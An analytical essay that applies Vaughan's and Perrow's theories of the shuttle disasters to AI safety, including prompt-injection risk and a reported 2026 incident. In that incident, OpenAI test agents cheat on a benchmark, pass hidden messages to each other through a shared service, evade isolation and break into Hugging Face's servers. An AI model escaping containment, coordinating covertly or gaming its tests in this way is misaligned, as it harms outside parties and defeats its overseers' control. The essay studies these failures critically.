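The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and hit the wing. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that investigators learned of debris strikes on every shuttle mission. NASA had expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles after each flight, so it treated foam damage as a maintenance matter. When a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

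This time the engineers had days to act, because they learned of the strike while Columbia was in orbit. They asked for military images of the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers canceled the first request and apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not used "proper channels." The managers then told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the images but didn't explain how. The engineers therefore had to prove the wing was in danger before they could get the images they needed to find out. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, was also due to manage the next mission's launch and wanted to avoid delaying it.

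Vaughan's and Perrow's theories each explain part of the Columbia accident. Before Challenger, booster engineers had written a series of increasingly worried memos. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing similar about foam, so in the years before Columbia there seems to have been little dissent for managers to suppress. Vaughan's account fits that period well. Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers raised the alarm, and managers with more authority refused to get the evidence the engineers wanted. This is much closer to what Perrow saw in the Challenger teleconference.

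The accident was also a test of the reforms NASA had made after Challenger. Vaughan and the Board describe many real changes, including a review of all the shuttle's critical parts and a larger role for astronauts in launch decisions. Others were incomplete or did not last:

| After Challenger | By the time of Columbia |
|---|---|
| NASA set up a headquarters safety office | The office lacked the direct authority the Rogers Commission had wanted, and local safety offices drew their money from the activities they oversaw |
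| NASA hired more safety staff | Budget cuts had reduced the staff, and contractors had taken over more of the work |
| NASA began tracking problems over time | The tracking had deteriorated, and NASA was slow to produce trend data for the Board |
| NASA promised to treat the shuttle as experimental and put safety before schedule | Managers again treated it as a routine vehicle, under pressure from space station deadlines |

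Vaughan blamed much of this on the White House and Congress, which gave NASA ambitious goals without enough money. She criticized the Rogers Commission for leaving them out of its explanation. This makes the contrast between culture and power less clear, since in her account politicians and NASA's leaders created the conditions that made the culture of production seem reasonable. Perrow similarly complained in his afterword that safety researchers rarely ask who has the power to impose efficiency goals on risky systems.

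The recurrence is good evidence that replacing managers at NASA had not fixed the causes of Challenger. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory as a whole, because the Board's comparison of the two accidents was partly her own work and is not independent confirmation. She also warns that people looking back after Columbia see the reforms that failed and overlook any accidents that other reforms prevented.

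It also does not show that either accident was inevitable. NASA never gave its safety office the authority that the Rogers Commission recommended, so nobody knows whether a stronger office would have stopped the flights with foam damage. In 2005 Vaughan concluded that both accidents "were preventable", which is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable" in her 1996 book and brings her closer to Perrow's view that Challenger was avoidable.

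Vaughan still held that organizations cannot be free of mistakes, because any system of people will produce consequences that nobody anticipated. This is close to Perrow's original claim about systems, and it is a weaker claim than calling one particular accident inevitable. The shuttle's record illustrates the difference. Feynman estimated from past performance that the risk of losing a shuttle was about 1 in 100 per flight. If that risk had stayed constant, NASA would have had only about a one-in-three chance of completing 113 flights, the number up to and including Columbia's last, without a loss. An accident was therefore likely at some point, even though people could have prevented each of the two that happened.

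After the Columbia accident, NASA sought a contractor to change its culture. It gave companies a few weeks to submit proposals and asked for data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years. The winning contractor surveyed the staff, 40 percent of whom responded, and planned to train managers to listen and encourage engineers to speak up. Vaughan objected that this did not change the schedule pressure or the distribution of power at NASA.

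## How AI safety writers use the two accounts

AI safety writers seem to use Perrow mostly to explain why AI systems behave unexpectedly, and Vaughan to explain why organizations keep trusting them. The evidence for this division is limited, because few of these writers name either sociologist and one prominent text does not divide the two accounts this way. Much of the writing about AI laboratories covers ignored warnings and schedule pressure without drawing on either theory.

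### Vaughan and the companies that use language models

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. It is about companies that build language models into their products and let the output trigger actions. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly treat this output as reliable, even though a model will not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can influence what it reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful, and some stop having people check the model's actions because "it worked last time." They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

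Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recommended the essay because it addressed an existing worry about prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness before it caused serious economic harm that made headlines.

Rehberger's argument matches part of Vaughan's account well, since NASA's engineers also counted each safe return as evidence that they had been right. The inference is arguably weaker in Rehberger's case. Hot gas left damage on the O-rings that engineers could measure, whereas a company that nobody has attacked learns very little about its defenses. Unlike the weather, an attacker can also wait for a good opportunity.

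Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, but at NASA people followed the protocols, and the deviation was in the hardware. Vaughan's theory is about how people who take a danger seriously can reason their way into accepting it. Rehberger points to what companies build, which shows that they trust the models but doesn't show how they came to trust them. Some companies may have studied the risk and gradually accepted more of it, as Vaughan describes. Others may never have thought about the risk, or may have copied a competitor, and her account doesn't clearly fit them.

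### Perrow and the behavior of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, explains the incident with Perrow's theory. Following Perrow, it claims that even flawless management cannot prevent every accident in a complex technology. It then argues that society should treat such accidents as a gift when people can work out what happened, because they let society prepare for deliberate attacks.

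The FAI essay's model is the response to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the founding of a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team began with four part-time workers, and FAI considers the wider network of such teams unfinished until 2005. The essay argues that AI needs similar institutions much sooner, because companies currently disclose incidents voluntarily.

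The history is a reasonable guide to what might help, but the essay gets Perrow partly wrong. It says he did not consider that society might find accidents cheaper than redesigning a technology, but he did, which is why he would have kept chemical plants and air traffic control. He objected to technologies where a single accident could be too destructive to learn from. FAI also does not test the incident against his definition of a normal accident. It treats complexity as sufficient, a standard Challenger would also meet.

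The label "normal accident" also affects who is blamed, since in Perrow's purest case nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make a related complaint about the word "rogue." They argue that investigators who focus on the models' behavior, rather than on the design of the environment and management's decisions, risk building OpenAI's defense for it. Calling the incident a normal accident before anyone has examined those decisions could have the same effect.

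Some arguments sound like Perrow's but do not depend on his theory. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) calls AI agents the most complex software people have ever built and discusses a proposal that companies let them respond first when a computer system fails. In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026) compares the Hugging Face incident to an industrial accident because it harmed a company that had no contract with OpenAI and had never agreed to the risk. Mogull adds that every organization giving agents credentials and network access is setting up "its own small chemical plant." Perrow put chemical plants among his complex, tightly coupled systems, but Mogull is writing about harm to outsiders and does not mention him. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, presents the incident as bound to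 happen. That isn't Perrow's claim either, since people can also see an accident coming because a company is skipping precautions.

The main exception to the division between the two sociologists is an older paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. Its chapter on organizations opens with Challenger, then presents Perrow's argument that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, illustrated with Three Mile Island. Readers could easily conclude that Challenger was a normal accident, which Perrow denied. The chapter then recommends a stronger safety culture and the practices of high reliability organizations, which come from the school that disputed Perrow's pessimism. It also uses Challenger to show that disasters happen even without much competitive pressure, since the space race had faded by 1986. Challenger is a poor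 example of this on Vaughan's account, in which NASA was under constant pressure from its budget and launch schedule.

Neither theory has been prominent in the debate about the safety resignations of autumn 2026. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, discusses a resignation from Anthropic together with the Hugging Face incident, and reports researchers' fears that the industry is racing ahead while safety measures lag. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, discusses the resignation alongside the companies' own admissions and finds their leaders' statements contradictory. These complaints about competition and sincerity could support an account like Vaughan's or Perrow's, depending on how the companies made decisions.

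### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was giving the agents a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents were supposed to work separately, and many of the training environments had no internet access. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared service for installing software. They left messages for one another in it and used its connection to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), which summarizes the company's technical report.

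| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. The security team rebuilds it, which also erases the messages. Tests resume, and the agents regain access |
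| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the intrusion and say so publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited.

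The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept going after they had the answer they needed, because they had read about the test online and thought the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

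The comparison below considers three explanations for the published facts: an unforeseen interaction, warning signs that people came to accept, and objections that managers overruled. FAI claims that this was a normal accident, but the rest of the comparison is this report's own inference from those facts.

### An unforeseen interaction?

The incident meets Perrow's definition only if its failures combined in a way nobody expected. Some of the record fits. A service for installing software became an unplanned link between agents that were supposed to be separate, like the leaking oil on the Dauntless Colocotronis. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of communicating came from training in which it deliberately taught models to work together. When the security team erased the message board in July, the leaders of the response did not know the board existed.

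Tight coupling fits less well, because two months passed between the first message and the intrusion, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. Once the agents had regained access, though, they reached Hugging Face within days.

There is also evidence that people could have foreseen the problem. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran exercises about losing control of an AI system at a laboratory. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the incident. (Their term "normal technology" does not refer to Perrow's normal accidents.) They admit they had been too confident that companies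 would take basic precautions.

Perrow's definition concerns the particular sequence of events, so foreseeing the danger in general does not settle whether the incident fits it. Deciding that would require evidence of whether the people who knew about the shared service and the agents' earlier cheating could reasonably have expected one to make the other dangerous. OpenAI's statement that a team saw both the messages and the internet access in late May makes it harder to argue that they could not have expected this.

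Perrow's theory also leaves out deliberate search. In his examples, small failures coincide by chance, but these agents were looking for weaknesses and combining them on purpose. Sabin reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded this. Such agents will probably find dangerous combinations in a system much sooner than they would occur by chance. This could make Perrow's pessimism more justified for AI than for reactors, but it also gives designers a specific cause to work on.

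### Accepted warning signs?

Vaughan's account would fit if OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' escapes, recognized them as a problem, decided they were tolerable, and then judged later escapes by that looser standard. The alert of 27 June is the best candidate, since staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network and let the test go on. The response to the July crash also resembles the pattern Vaughan described, since engineers fixed the immediate fault and resumed testing.

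The OpenAI case lacks the reasoning that connects one decision to the next. At NASA, the same group looked at damaged O-rings for years and wrote down why each new level of damage was acceptable. At OpenAI, a team saw the behavior in May, on-call staff saw an alert in June, and in July leaders, by OpenAI's account, did not grasp its significance. This looks more like structural secrecy than the normalization of deviance, because people cannot come to accept a problem they have not heard of.

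Normalization may have occurred earlier and on a larger scale. OpenAI says that AI systems have long cheated on tasks, and that it finds and patches such cases. Most are simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer. Staff used to patching them might have seen the first escapes as more cases to patch, as NASA came to see foam strikes on the shuttle as a maintenance problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) says that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as a result of how the models pursued hard tasks. This is consistent with normalization but does not establish it.

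Whether the reduced safeguards fit Vaughan's account also depends on why OpenAI reduced them. If it relaxed them for each test because the previous tests had ended safely, that would be close to what she described. If it decided that a capability test required fewer safeguards, it made one risky choice rather than gradually drifting into risk. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning by the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that laboratories often have not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally.

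Sabin quotes OpenAI's statement that "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by reading documents written before the accident. Internal messages from May and June would be much better evidence than the company's later summary.

### Overruled objections?

The strongest published evidence for an account like Perrow's is about events before the incident. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before it to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) quotes another passage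 from the story, in which the employees say OpenAI added no new security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

This resembles the Challenger teleconference in that people with more authority put the schedule ahead of a concern raised by people with less. But Thiokol's engineers had objected to a particular launch because of a particular joint, whereas the reported emails are about monitoring in general. The emails would be much stronger evidence if they had included a warning that agents might reach the internet or other companies. It would also matter whether the executives gave the employees a technical answer as well as a deadline.

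General warnings are common in a large company. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A long history of warnings makes neglect more plausible, but it also means that any accident would probably follow some warning, so finding one proves less than it seems to.

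Even a clear refusal would not fully settle whether Perrow's or Vaughan's account fits better. If the executives knew the monitoring was inadequate and used their authority to end the discussion, Perrow's argument about power would apply. If they and most of their staff thought it normal to give up some monitoring for speed, the same emails would be evidence of what Vaughan calls a culture of production. The published part of the exchange does not show which of these was the case.

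Marcus compares the incident to the Ford Pinto scandal, which made Ford notorious for putting cost before safety, and wants OpenAI's management replaced. Vaughan also began by blaming calculating managers for Challenger, but she found that explanation false of NASA. It could still be true of OpenAI. However, NASA's managers left their jobs after Challenger and the agency still lost Columbia, so new management would not be enough if the schedule and incentives stayed the same.

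Better evidence may come from the official inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues list investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. Such work can help show whether the agents' actions were foreseeable, but explaining why people let the tests continue would require studying the company.

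### Do AI laboratories have standards to deviate from?

The main objection to applying Vaughan's theory to AI laboratories is that the laboratories have few settled standards. Vaughan could measure how far NASA engineers' judgment had shifted because they had started from a clear prediction. Laboratories are still working out how to test and contain their models, so a practice that looks deviant to a critic may never have violated a standard. FAI notes a similar problem in the Morris case, where a Cornell commission found that the student had worked in a computing culture without clear security norms.

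The leading laboratories have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions each level of danger requires. Voss (2026), in the short news article *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework worked in August 2026, when the company paused its largest training run of a certain kind after researchers gave a new model the framework's "Critical" cybersecurity rating. The article also reports that Anthropic had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, under competitive pressure.

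A laboratory that openly revises its own framework breaks no rule, which makes the comparison with NASA closer, since NASA also widened its limits through official reviews. Vaughan's theory would apply if people at the laboratory revised the framework because they had come to see a risk as smaller after nothing went wrong. It would explain less if they still thought the risk was as large as before and changed the policy to keep up with rivals.

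The Hugging Face incident also shows that a standard need not be a published policy. OpenAI had decided that certain agents should not reach the internet or talk to one another. An agent that did either departed from the design, as an eroded O-ring did, and anyone could see this without an industry-wide rule. So the objection seems weaker for containing agents than for harder questions, such as how much evidence a laboratory needs before it can call a model safe.

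Borrowing more standards from older industries might not help. Checklists work well in aviation because people understand the tasks and can rehearse the failures, which is not true of most AI research. If a laboratory adopted expensive procedures that did not fit its work, its staff might soon treat them as a formality, which would be a new way to normalize deviance. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies are governed, partly to make sure the companies use the control methods that already exist, which is a more modest aim than copying NASA or the airlines.

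NASA's history is also a limited guide to AI safety because AI models change faster than the shuttle did. The shuttle's design changed slowly, so engineers had at least some reason to learn from earlier flights. AI laboratories replace their models often, and a good record with one model is weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

The largest practical difference between studying NASA and studying OpenAI may be access to evidence. Vaughan could study NASA in detail because it was a public agency and she could read or request its records. Most of the corresponding records at OpenAI are private, so outsiders can read them only if the company publishes them, employees leak them or investigators force their release.
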